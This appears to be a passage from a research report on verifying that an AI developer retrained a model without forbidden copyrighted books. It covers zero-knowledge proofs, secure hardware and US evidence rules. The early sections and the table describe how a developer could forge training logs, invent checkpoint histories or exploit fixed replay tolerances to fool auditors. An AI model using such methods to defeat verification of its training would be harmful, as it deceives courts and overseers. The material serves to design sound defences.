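Forging the old model's complete record would probably take more computation than honest retraining. Kong and colleagues tried 200 candidate batches at each step. If the developer tried 200 replacements for just the forbidden 0.16 per cent of each batch, the search would take about a third as much computation as the original training run. Unless the developer had saved the weights from before every step, it would also have to repeat the run to recreate them. A model of that size might need far more than 200 attempts per step.

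Removing one novel from a largely honest record would take much less computation, because the developer would need to recreate the weights at only about 30 steps, starting each time from a nearby checkpoint. Forgery is therefore a greater danger when a dispute concerns a few stray works than when a developer tries to pass off the whole old model as clean.

### Inventing a training history

Another kind of attack fabricates the checkpoints as well as the data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues developed it to show how a model thief could defeat proof-of-learning. They invented a series of checkpoints leading to the stolen model, then adjusted the training data until each step appeared to pass. In most of their tests, this took less computation than honest training.

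Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack depended on lenient settings. In one case, the earlier team had saved checkpoints 100 steps apart and allowed a normalised error of 10 per cent. When Fang and colleagues made both settings ten times stricter, the attack stopped working. The verifier, not the developer, should therefore choose the checkpoint interval and the allowed error.

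But Fang and colleagues, who included several of the scheme's original designers, also found attacks that required less computation and did not depend on the checkpoint interval. The first exploits a fixed tolerance for differences between the recorded and recomputed results. If every recorded change in the weights is much smaller than this tolerance, the results will always be close enough to pass, whatever data the log lists. This attack worked even when the verifier replayed every step, and it required almost no computation.

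The remedy is to scale the tolerance to the distance the weights moved. If the record and the replay each move the weights by 1 unit, but at right angles to each other, they end about 1.4 units apart. A fixed tolerance of 10 units would accept this gap, but a rule that the gap must be smaller than either movement would reject it. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, a rule of this kind stopped every attack known at the time, though they could not prove that it would stop all others. Choi and colleagues' normalised error follows the same principle.

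The other attack works against a verifier who replays only the training steps that changed the model's weights the most. The cheater makes those steps genuine and falsifies others. If the verifier also replays random stretches of training, any step could be checked, although this can still miss a few false ones.

These defences work best against someone who has to invent a whole training history, as a thief would. Thudi and colleagues point out that the developer already has a genuine history and may need to alter only a few steps. A record can therefore withstand every known attack a thief would use and still omit a book that the model was trained on.

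| Falsification | Cost to the developer | Check that exposes it | What can remain undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the log or manifest | A few minutes of staff time | A hash deposited before the edit | Entries that were false from the start |
| Leaving a source off the list | No extra computation, but some employees must know | Replay, storage logs and testimony | A book used in only a few steps |
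| Hiding an earlier phase of training | Less than an honest run | Starting weights fixed by a data-dependent seed, and replay of the opening stretches | Influence through the old model's outputs |
| Serving a different model | A complete clean run | Hashes of the files on the servers, and secret test questions | Switches between inspections |
| Inventing a history for existing weights | Almost nothing if the tolerance is fixed | A scaled tolerance, random replays and a data-dependent seed | Attacks that nobody has found yet |
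| Replacing one book in a genuine log | A search at about 30 steps | Exact replay on the original type of hardware | Possibly the whole book, if the verifier has to allow for rounding |
| Replacing all 200,000 books in the old log | Probably more than a complete run | Replay, and a data-dependent seed | Unknown for large models |
| Listing a lawful copy of the same text | The price of the copy | Receipts, dates and the publisher's confirmation | Everything, if the purchase records are false too |

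## Can cryptographic proofs or secure hardware replace trust in the developer?

A replay checks only the steps the verifier picks, and the tolerance it needs on ordinary hardware leaves some room for a false record. The verifier also has to see the developer's confidential data. A zero-knowledge proof could remove all of these limitations. It is a calculation that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to training. The developer proves that it correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset, and the verifier learns nothing else about the model or the data. For the hypothetical developer, this would establish the production claim, that the listed data alone produced the weights.

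### From training data to a proof

The developer begins by committing to the dataset and the starting weights, for instance with the root of a Merkle tree.

It then has to express training as exact arithmetic. Most proof systems use a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a large prime, where nothing is ever rounded. The developer scales its decimals up to whole numbers, so that 0.25 might become 250. Matrix multiplication consists of additions and multiplications, so it converts easily. Other operations need extra work, such as ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) have the developer also commit to the absolute value $z'$ of each input $z$, and to a number $s$ that is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one. The proof then checks that the input and the output $a$ satisfy

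$z = (2s - 1)\,z', \qquad a = s\,z'$

For an input of −3, $z'$ is 3 and $s$ is 0, which gives the correct output of 0.

The third step is to prove each update. Random tests make this possible without repeating the whole calculation. To check a claimed matrix product $C = AB$, for example, a verifier can choose a random list of numbers $r$ and test whether

$A(Br) = Cr$

For matrices with $n$ rows and columns, this test takes about $n^2$ multiplications instead of $n^3$. In a field of $p$ numbers, a wrong product passes with probability at most $1/p$. The test fails on ordinary GPU arithmetic because the two sides round differently even when $C$ is correct. Most proof systems for large models use a related method called sumcheck. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), sumcheck reduces a sum of $2^k$ terms to $k$ short rounds, each with a fresh random challenge.

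Finally, the developer combines the proofs. Each new proof also certifies that the previous one was valid, so the last one covers the entire run. In Kaizen, a system built by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, the final proof is 1.36 megabytes and a verifier can check it in 103 milliseconds, however many steps the run had.

### What proving costs the developer

Producing the proofs takes far longer than checking them. Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove each training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 15 minutes per step for a later version of Kaizen. Sun and colleagues reported less than a second per step for a model of similar size, but they used a different network, and Kaizen's time includes folding each step into the combined proof.

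For large language models, the available systems prove only LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on to the model. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. Xia and colleagues tested another system, VeriLoRA, on a model with 7 billion parameters and measured a slowdown of 5,000 to 11,100 times. VeriLoRA's developers had put it at about 1,000 times.

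| System | What it proves | Parameters | Proving time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Full training | 10 million | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | Full training | 10 million | 22 minutes |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | LoRA fine-tuning | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | LoRA fine-tuning | 7 billion | 38 seconds for 64 tokens, 253 for 2,048 |
| VeriLoRA | LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion | 45 seconds for 64 tokens, 327 for 2,048 |

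If the hypothetical developer's run normally took three months, a slowdown of 5,000 to 11,100 times would make it take 1,250 to 2,800 years on the same hardware. Proving full training would probably be slower still, because every weight changes at every step.

These proofs take a lot of computation partly because GPUs are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate result. For one LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues report that the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fits on one GPU only because it handles the layers one at a time.

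Newer software manages memory better. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that proves that a model with about 33 gigabytes of weights produced a given output. The system stores only the values passed between layers and recomputes the rest when needed, so a proof for 16,384 tokens fits on a single GPU. But the proof shows only that a finished model ran correctly, which is a much smaller task than proving how it was trained.

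### Proving only a sample of the run

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a developer can avoid most of this overhead by committing to everything but proving only a small part of it. They have not built their design, and they expect a working prototype to take about three years.

Before training, the developer publishes a hash covering the dataset, the initial weights and a private description of the model. During training, the developer's GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step. A device belonging to the auditor separately hashes the traffic between machines, because otherwise the developer could invent consistent hashes for a run that never took place. When the auditor picks a step, the developer reruns it and proves that randomly chosen numbers in the results are correct.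 The proof follows the GPU's own rounding rules, so the developer can train in its usual number format. If 4,605 random entries in a matrix are checked, the chance of missing an error that affects 1 per cent of its entries is about one in $10^{20}$.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these measures would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model on a $100 million budget. The proofs would cost about $326,000, which would cover thousands of small checks but only ten complete training steps out of 100,000. Proving each complete step would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours.

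These figures don't contradict the slowdowns that Xia and colleagues measured, because the design leaves nearly all of the run unproved. Its estimate for a complete step, roughly 7,000 GPU-hours for 2,048 tokens, even looks cautious by comparison. If VeriLoRA's time for the same number of tokens grew in proportion to model size, a 405-billion-parameter model would need only about three GPU-hours, though that figure is for the easier task of LoRA fine-tuning in simpler arithmetic.

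The estimate of 2 to 10 per cent overhead is less certain. Most of that overhead comes from making training deterministic, and the researchers measured this part on a 7-billion-parameter model using only eight GPUs. They only estimated the overhead from hashing. Xia and colleagues cite a fine-tuning system that also saves intermediate results for later checks, and its developers report an overhead of 11 to 36 per cent.

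The assumption of 2,048 tokens also matters for the forbidden books. A batch in the hypothetical run contains 15 million tokens, or about 7,300 slices of that size, so a proof about one slice would say little about text hidden in another. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a formula for detecting undeclared data. If the developer trains on $\alpha$ times as much data as it declared, $Q$ random checks of the inputs expose it with probability

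$P = 1 - \alpha^{-Q}$

If the developer secretly added all 200,000 books to its 15 trillion tokens, $\alpha$ would be 1.0016, and about 2,900 checks would have a 99 per cent chance of finding some of the text. If it added only one book, the same chance would require about 576 million checks. Cryptographic checks make each result harder to dispute, but sampling with them is no more likely to find a single book than sampling with ordinary replays.

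The design also depends on solving 13 open problems. The researchers think the riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the calculation of gradients) in the GPU's own arithmetic. Nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a full language model. A run of this size might also contain 100 to 1,000 undetected chip errors, and an auditor can't tell a single error from deliberate tampering. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or training across several data centres.

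### A proof of a score says little about the data

Researchers also use "proof of training" for a much weaker statement. In zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. This proof doesn't involve the training data, and Liang and colleagues point out that it differs from proving that a particular dataset and learning algorithm produced the model.

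This greatly reduces the computation needed, since the amount doesn't depend on the length of the training run. For 512 tokens, the prototype took 41 to 59 seconds to prove the operations it covers for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But the old model, trained on the pirated books, could pass a test of general ability as easily as its replacement.

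A verifier could still use the method to run a memorisation test without seeing the weights. After the developer had committed to the model, the verifier would choose passages from the forbidden books, and the developer would have to prove the model's score on them. As with recited passages, an unusually good score would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a breach.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, propose a middle course of proving that a model is close to the best possible fit to the committed data. This connects the model to a dataset, but it is hard to see how it would work for a large language model, because very different sets of weights can fit the same text about equally well.

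Proofs about a finished model are more useful for the deployment claim, which is that customers are using the model the verifier examined. The developer could attach a proof to an answer to show that the committed model produced it. Xia and colleagues list a company that reports proving 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one GPU, which would be fast enough for spot checks.

### Proving that the books are absent

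A proof of training connects the weights to a dataset, but the verifier also needs proof that the dataset excludes the books. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that combines both proofs for users who ask a company to delete their data and want evidence that it complied.

The company keeps one list of hashes for its training data and another for deleted records. After each change to the model, it proves that it carried out the agreed training or unlearning procedure, that no record is on both lists, and that it has removed nothing from the deleted list. A user then needs only a short proof that their record is on the deleted list, which implies that it isn't in the training data. If the company later put the record back, its next proof would fail.

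The experiments were tiny. For a simple linear model trained on 100 records with ten numbers each, proving the original training took about four and a half minutes, and proving a retraining without ten of the records took about five. The proof for a neural network with four hidden units took 24 minutes. Nearly all of this time went to proving the training, since the proofs of absence took less than a second each. Some approximate unlearning methods were up to five times faster to prove than retraining, but they would not satisfy a court order for clean retraining.

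The system also treats two copies of the same text as different records if they have different identifiers, so the near-duplicate problem in the book case remains. Eisenhofer and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest company could re-add a deleted item under a fake user's name, but they leave this problem out of scope.

A proof could also cover a near-duplicate search. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first proves that the committed data produced the committed model. Auditors can later request the result of any calculation, such as a search for passages from the forbidden books, without seeing the data.

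Proving the exclusion claim cryptographically might be practical long before proving the training run is. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that 1,024 GPUs can prove a billion elementary equations per second, and that one hash takes about 75 of them. At that rate, proving one hash for the phrase starting at each of the 15 trillion tokens would take about 13 days. A full search involves more than hashing, so proving it would take longer, but weeks or months rather than centuries. The developer could then use this proof for the exclusion claim and rely on replays for the production claim.

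### The proof software also needs checking

A valid proof establishes only the statement its programmers encoded, which may not be the one the court intended. Xia and colleagues found such a mismatch in a reworked version of zkLLM, a system for proving a model's output. The code did not tie the model's weights to the claim being proved, so a proof still passed after someone changed the weights. A court's expert would have to examine the software before relying on its results, as with the proprietary library behind Open-1B.

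Many of these systems also depend on the same kind of mathematics as older digital signatures. The commitments in zkDL, for example, are secure only if the discrete logarithm problem is hard, and a large quantum computer could solve it. Anyone able to solve it could forge a proof or an older signature. Xia and colleagues note that proof systems built on hash functions are plausibly safe from quantum computers, which makes them a better choice for a record that has to last 20 years.

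### Processors that sign what they ran

Secure hardware avoids the extra computation needed to prove arithmetic by having the chip sign a record of what it ran. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. It hashes the program and data it loads, runs the program, and produces an attestation by signing the hashes with a key that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for. The verifier checks the signature, then compares the hashes with the published training code and the committed manifest. The program runs in the usual number format, so it slows down by a percentage rather than by a factor of thousands.

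Published overheads come from tests on small models or from systems that protect only part of the work. Atlas, the system for lineage records, slowed training by less than 8 per cent in tests on small models. The fine-tuning system with an overhead of 11 to 36 per cent uses trusted hardware only to repeat a sample of the work. It must also store 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples on a 14-billion-parameter model. These figures don't measure the overhead of protecting a complete pretraining run.

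According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, current secure hardware is typically unsuitable for training the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The hypothetical model's weights would take up only 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, but its training would still be spread over thousands of GPUs. A complete attestation would have to cover all of these GPUs and the connections between them.

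The verifier also has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and how they manage their keys. A US court may accept this if the manufacturer has no stake in the case, but the manufacturer may also be a major supplier to the developer. Published attacks that rely on physical access to protected processors matter because the developer owns the machines. The FAR.AI report suggests enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it. A court could also require the developer to train in a data centre run by someone else.

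Secure hardware could also strengthen some of the methods that require less computation. Training Witnesses, which records and spot-checks each step during the run, relies on the assumption that the developer cannot alter its scrambled code. Running the same program in a protected processor would replace that assumption with trust in the chip.

### What happened before the commitment

Both methods start from the dataset the developer committed to. If that dataset includes a pirated novel under a false label, a zero-knowledge proof will still be valid, and a secure processor will still sign an accurate statement of the files it loaded. Akgül and colleagues include licence information in their commitments, so their system can enforce a limit on how much text comes from each source, but it can't check whether that information is true.

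The same applies to text that someone rewrote beforehand. The developer could have the old model paraphrase all 200,000 books, delete the originals and commit to the paraphrases. The proof of training would be valid, and so would a proof that no forbidden file was in the dataset.

An order could start the proof earlier by requiring the developer to commit to its raw files and prove every conversion and filtering step after that. It could also replace the list of forbidden works with a list of permitted ones. Publishers would sign the files they had licensed to the developer, and the developer would prove that every training document came from a signed file. That could work for a model trained entirely on licensed books, but most of the hypothetical developer's 15 trillion tokens come from web pages, which usually have nobody to sign for them.

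## Would a court admit training logs and hashes, and how much would they count for?

Suppose the developer has finished its clean run. It filed a root hash of its dataset with the court before the run, logged all one million steps, and hired an expert to replay some of them. A judge has to decide whether each record is genuine, whether the developer may use it as evidence, and whether to believe it. These are separate decisions under the Federal Rules of Evidence, and a log can be genuine and admissible without proving much.

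When a company reports to the FTC under a consent order, the agency can accept whatever proof it likes, and the rules of evidence matter only if a dispute reaches court. They cover civil cases and most contempt proceedings. Disputes about whether a company obeyed an order usually have no jury, and a judge sitting alone will often admit a doubtful record but give it little weight.

### Is the log genuine?

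Under Rule 901(a), the developer has to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the exhibit is the log of this training run. Testimony from someone who knows the record, such as the engineer who ran the cluster, is often enough. For machine output, the developer can instead use Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result".

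That alternative can be harder to satisfy than it looks. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the online edition of the Texas Law Review, examines 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discuss the rule. The evidence was admissible, or potentially admissible, in 12 cases and inadmissible in seven. Nearly all of it came from fairly complex devices, such as phones, computers and vehicle trackers. But the party offering the evidence had relied on Rule 901(b)(9) in only two cases, and 13 of the opinions also mentioned authentication by a witness with knowledge.

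Several of these courts wanted proof of accuracy as well as origin. In New York, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of encrypted messages with a certificate of authenticity. The judge refused to admit them all in advance because the certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability" of the information. A Mississippi court found certificates for data from a UPS truck inadequate because they did not address the accuracy of the tracking system. The essay criticises the rule for mixing authentication with reliability, which normally requires much more proof.

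Seven exclusions in 19 cases don't show how often courts exclude such evidence in general, because judges rarely write opinions about evidence that nobody disputes. But the people who wrote the forbidden books would certainly dispute the developer's log, so the developer should prepare to prove that its logging software works, even if an engineer's testimony might satisfy a judge.

### A certificate instead of a witness

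Live witnesses can be expensive even when nobody seriously doubts a record. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) gives an example from the 2013 court-martial of Chelsea Manning, who had leaked classified information to WikiLeaks. Prosecutors wanted to use an archived copy of a WikiLeaks page, but the judge would admit it only if the archive's custodian of records travelled from San Francisco to Maryland to testify.

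Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person certify in writing that a record came from an electronic system that produces accurate results. Rule 902(11) allows a similar certificate for ordinary business records. Both rules require that the other side receive written notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate.

Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data. Its committee note (the official commentary on the rule) says that copies are ordinarily authenticated by comparing hashes, and that identical hashes are reliable evidence that two files are exact duplicates. If an engineer copies the training log to a drive and certifies that the hashes match, the court can treat the drive as a true copy. But the hashes would also match if the software had left the forbidden books out of the log, so a match doesn't prove that the original log was accurate.

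According to the note to Rule 902(13), a certificate for a spreadsheet shows only that the spreadsheet came from the computer, and the other side can still argue that the information in it is unreliable.

In a dispute over a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the authors would presumably contest any certificate for the training log, and the developer would still have to call its engineer to testify. Certificates would probably save more time with records held by outsiders. A cloud company could certify its access logs, and a publisher its delivery records, without sending anyone to court.

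### What the certificate would have to contain

No court appears to have approved a certificate for a training log. The outline below applies to the developer's run the text of Rule 902(13) and the objections that succeeded in New York and Mississippi.

| The certificate would state | The authors' lawyers would ask |
|---|---|
| Who is certifying, what their job is, and how they know the logging system | Did this person work on the run, and do they own shares in the company? |
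| The software and its version, what it records at each step (time, batch hash, settings, loss), and that it does so automatically | Did the version change during the run? Could data reach the GPUs without passing through this software? |
| How the person knows the entries are accurate, for instance because they recomputed the batch hashes for 1,000 random steps and all of them matched | Who chose the steps, and did anyone outside the company repeat the test? |
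| That the log has an entry for every step, and when and why the run restarted | Are there other runs, or later rounds of training, with logs of their own? |
| Who could alter the log, and what trace an alteration would leave | Could an administrator have switched that protection off? |
| Which entries people typed in | Are those entries hearsay? |
| That the exhibit's hash matches the original's, with the date of the copy | What shows that the original was true? |

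The person would sign under penalty of perjury.

The statement about accuracy needs the most care, because the certificates in New York and Mississippi failed for lack of one. It should describe a test and its result instead of repeating the rule's wording. The test in the table would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of the entries are wrong. That should be ample for authentication, but it still allows for up to 3,000 false entries in a million. A single forbidden novel, well shuffled, would affect only about 30 steps, so the test could miss it.

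A statement that the developer "trained the model without the books" doesn't belong in the certificate, because it is a person's conclusion about what the records mean, not a description of an electronic process. A witness would have to defend that conclusion under cross-examination.

The timing of notice could also cause trouble. According to the committee note, an opponent may need to hire a technical expert before it can challenge electronic evidence, and this affects whether the notice was fair. A few days might be enough for a phone's call log, but an opponent could reasonably ask for months to examine a million training steps and 15 billion document hashes.

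### Which entries are hearsay?

Hearsay is a statement that a person made outside the current hearing and that a party offers to prove that it is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* explains that purely machine-made information is not hearsay because a machine is not a "person" and its output is not a "statement". The time of a training step, the loss the program calculated and the hash of a batch should therefore not be hearsay.

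Training records also contain many statements written by people. An engineer might note that the team skipped 300 batches because the text was corrupted, or an employee might label a folder "public domain". These entries are hearsay if the developer offers them to prove that the text was corrupted or that the folder's contents were lawful to use. They remain hearsay even if a program copies them automatically, because a "public domain" label repeated beside a million file names is still one employee's claim.

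The same article describes *United States v. Browne*, a criminal case in which prosecutors offered Facebook chats as the company's business records. The Third Circuit accepted that Facebook's records could show which accounts had exchanged messages and when. It refused to treat the messages themselves as business records, because Facebook didn't verify or rely on what its users wrote. By the same reasoning, the developer's storage records could show that a file arrived on 3 May with a certain licence label, but not that the label was correct.

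The hearsay rule is much more favorable to the authors. A party's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them, and this usually includes what employees wrote about their work. The authors could therefore use an engineer's message such as "put the novels back, the scores dropped" against the developer. The developer, however, would need an exception to the hearsay rule to use a message such as "all novels removed" to prove that the novels were gone.

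### Records kept for business and records made for court

The most useful hearsay exception is Rule 803(6), which covers business records. Someone with knowledge of the event, or someone relying on that person's information, must have made the record at or near the time it happened. The company must have kept the record in the course of a regular activity, and must have made such records as a regular practice. A custodian's testimony or a Rule 902(11) certificate can establish these conditions. The other side can still have the record excluded by showing that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy.

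The engineer's note about corrupted text fits well if engineers write such notes in every run and rely on them when something breaks. A "compliance diary" that the developer started after the court's order is more doubtful. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway offered a statement that a train driver, who had since died, had given two days after a collision. The Supreme Court upheld its exclusion, even though the railway regularly took such statements, because they were used mainly in lawsuits and not in running trains.

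The developer can reply that a company under a long-running order has to keep compliance records as part of its business. Courts do admit many records that companies keep because a regulator requires them. But here the company benefits from the records it writes, and the people writing them know that a judge may read them. It is safer to put compliance information into the records that engineers already use to restart and debug a run, because an engineer who relies on the batch log to resume after a crash has a practical reason to keep it accurate.

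Machine-made entries don't need the exception, so *Palmer* mainly threatens the written notes. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* argues that in criminal cases, too, machine-generated information is not barred just because someone prepared it for litigation. A judge may still question the entries because of who configured the machine.

Suppliers' statements add another layer of hearsay. If the developer's lineage record contains the entry "publisher X confirmed the licence by email", the entry and the email are separate out-of-court statements, and each needs its own exception to the hearsay rule. It would be simpler for the publisher to certify its own contract and delivery records, or to send a witness.

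### Summaries of records nobody can read

The developer's manifest would fill 300 million pages if printed at 50 hashes to a page. Rule 1006 lets a party use a summary, chart or calculation to prove the content of material that is too voluminous to examine conveniently in court. The rule requires that the underlying material be admissible and that the other parties be able to examine or copy it. Since December 2024 it has expressly allowed the summary itself as evidence, whether or not the underlying records have been introduced.

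The authors are therefore entitled to see the records behind the summary, though a judge could issue a confidentiality order that lets only their experts see them. A developer that wants to keep its manifest entirely secret can't rely on Rule 1006.

The rule also limits what counts as a summary. A table of document counts by source, or of restarts and their dates, only condenses the record. The statement "None of the 200,000 books is present" goes beyond condensing the record if the developer reached it with a near-duplicate search, because the result depends on search settings that someone has to explain and defend.

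### What an expert could say

That person would be an expert witness, whose testimony must satisfy Rule 702. The party offering the testimony must show that, more likely than not, it will help the court, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. Judges commonly consider whether anyone has tested a method, how often it gives wrong results, whether other specialists have reviewed it, and whether the field accepts it.

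Exact replay of a deterministic run should hold up well in court, because the expert can explain why the result has to match bit for bit, show that it did, and invite the other side to repeat the calculation. A near-duplicate search is also defensible if the verifier planted altered copies and measured how many the search missed. Replay within a tolerance on ordinary hardware is easier to challenge, because published measurements of honest and forged errors come from models thousands of times smaller than the developer's. The authors' lawyer could also quote Choi and colleagues' warning about copyright cases.

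If 300 randomly chosen training steps replay exactly, an expert can rule out widespread use of undeclared data, but can't conclude that no forbidden book entered the run. Since 2023, Rule 702 has stated more clearly that an expert's opinion must reflect a reliable application of the method, so a judge could admit the replay and exclude the broader claim.

Rule 703 also lets experts rely on material that the court would not admit by itself, if specialists in the field would reasonably use it, but it restricts what the expert may then disclose to a jury. For instance, an expert could use an engineer's note to work out why a run restarted, but the note would not become independent proof of the reason. A court that distrusts both sides' witnesses can appoint its own expert.

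### The proposed rule on machine-generated evidence

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on software to reach an opinion. It is less clear whether the rule applies when a party offers the software's conclusion without an expert. In August 2025, the judiciary published a draft Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the draft, "machine-generated evidence" that would be subject to Rule 702 if a witness gave it would have to meet the same reliability standards. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

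The proposal drew testimony at two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts these rules. The free-market Washington Legal Foundation objected that, taken literally, "machine-generated" covers even a computer printout (WLF, 2026). The Justice Department wrote that the rule was "likely to create problems where few problems currently exist" (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). Others thought the rule was overdue. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

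The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026 but did not advance it. The new version covers only AI, which it defines as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

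In June, the Standing Committee, which supervises the drafting committees, also took no action and returned the rule for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The next step was a symposium in October 2026. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a paper from the business-backed group Lawyers for Civil Justice, says the symposium's purpose was to decide whether the draft was necessary and, if so, how to make it workable.

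The symposium does not seem to have saved the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing the prominent project". There appear to be no reports of a formal vote to adopt or abandon it. Even if the committee revives the draft, it could not take effect before December 2029, according to the Texas essay.

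A raw training log would probably fall outside either version. An entry stating that step 412,000 used a batch with a certain hash records an event, and an engineer could testify to it without giving an expert opinion. The revised definition makes this clearer, since logging software makes no predictions or recommendations. A lawyer might argue that the loss figures are a product of AI because they measure a model's predictions, but recording a measurement is different from drawing an expert's conclusion from it.

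The draft is more relevant to an automated audit, such as one in which the developer gives its logs and dataset to an AI agent and the agent reports that "the model contains no tainted data". A human who gave that conclusion in court would be testifying as an expert. If the developer offered the report through an employee who had merely started the program, that would be close to the situation the draft was meant to cover. The results of an embedding search might also fall under the draft, because the search uses a trained model to determine which passages are similar. The draft would be less likely to cover a search for exact hashes.

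Furman's committee also suggested points for judges to consider, including what records a system keeps, whether somebody can reproduce or audit its output, and whether independent evaluators have access to it. These points have no official force, but a judge assessing an automated audit could sensibly consider them now. The committee stressed that a Rule 902(13) certificate does not establish reliability.

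Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises a different solution from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI so that a witness could not simply repeat a chatbot's conclusion. Some AI statements would still be admissible under exceptions. Furman's committee considers the existing hearsay rule a poor fit because hearsay is usually tested by cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

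### If the authors say the log is a fake

A language model developer could easily fabricate a plausible training log. The committee has a second draft, Rule 901(c), for evidence that a party claims was fabricated with generative AI. The committee wrote it mainly for fake video and audio, but its definition includes text and other digital content. The party challenging the log would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it was fabricated. The developer would then have to show that the log was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901(a) sets.

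The draft would fit training records awkwardly. It would apply to false entries that the developer had a chatbot write, but not to identical entries that an employee typed or an ordinary script produced. The committee has held the draft back because few courts have faced the problem. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a challenge to deepfake evidence, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

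For now, a judge would apply the ordinary low standard to admission and leave most suspicions about the log to the question of weight.

### How much the records would count for

The weight of the log depends on how hard it would have been to falsify and on who else supports it. An early commitment, replays by an outside expert, and a cloud provider's records showing the same start times all add weight. The log loses weight if all the evidence comes from employees who reported to the same manager.

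The burden of proof may matter as much as the evidence. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the new model was trained on some of the forbidden books. If the order requires the developer to prove that it wasn't before releasing the model, the developer loses. If the order only forbids using the books, the authors would probably have to bring a contempt motion, and federal courts generally require clear and convincing evidence of a violation. A 60 per cent chance falls short of that standard, so the developer would win. An order should therefore state who has to prove what, and to which standard.

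When a party loses training logs or other electronic information because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them for litigation, and nothing can replace them, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge order measures to cure the harm. But the judge may presume that the lost information was unfavourable to that party only after finding that it intended to deprive its opponent of the information. A developer that carelessly overwrote its checkpoints might escape that presumption. An order that allowed the model's release only if the developer produced every checkpoint would leave less room for argument, because the developer would bear the consequences of any missing checkpoint.

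### Timestamps and ledgers in the EU and China

EU law gives some technical records an advantage that US federal rules do not. Under the eIDAS regulation of 2014, a qualified timestamp comes from a provider that meets set requirements and is under official supervision. Courts must presume that its date and time are accurate and that the data attached to it has not changed. Courts cannot reject other electronic timestamps merely because they are electronic or unqualified, but they do not have to presume the same about them.

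A 2024 amendment added qualified electronic ledgers, whose entries are presumed to be in the correct order and unaltered. If the developer recorded each batch hash in one, the opposing party would have to disprove the order of the entries, rather than the developer having to prove it. The presumption would not cover whether the developer had recorded every batch.

Chinese courts have more experience with hashed records. In 2018, the Hangzhou Internet Court accepted web pages as evidence in a copyright case after an online service captured them and stored their hashes on public blockchains. The court examined the service's independence and how it captured the pages, as well as the hashes. Later that year, the Supreme People's Court directed internet courts to accept electronic data whose authenticity a party could prove with methods such as hashes, trusted timestamps or blockchains.

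Under the Supreme People's Court's 2021 rules on online litigation, if a blockchain record passes its technical check, a court may find that nobody has altered the data since it went on the chain, unless other evidence shows otherwise. If the other side gives reasons to think the data was already false when it was uploaded, the court must examine where it came from and how it was produced. A court could therefore find that the hypothetical developer's manifest had not been altered since the day of its commitment, but the authors could still challenge everything the developer did to the list before then.

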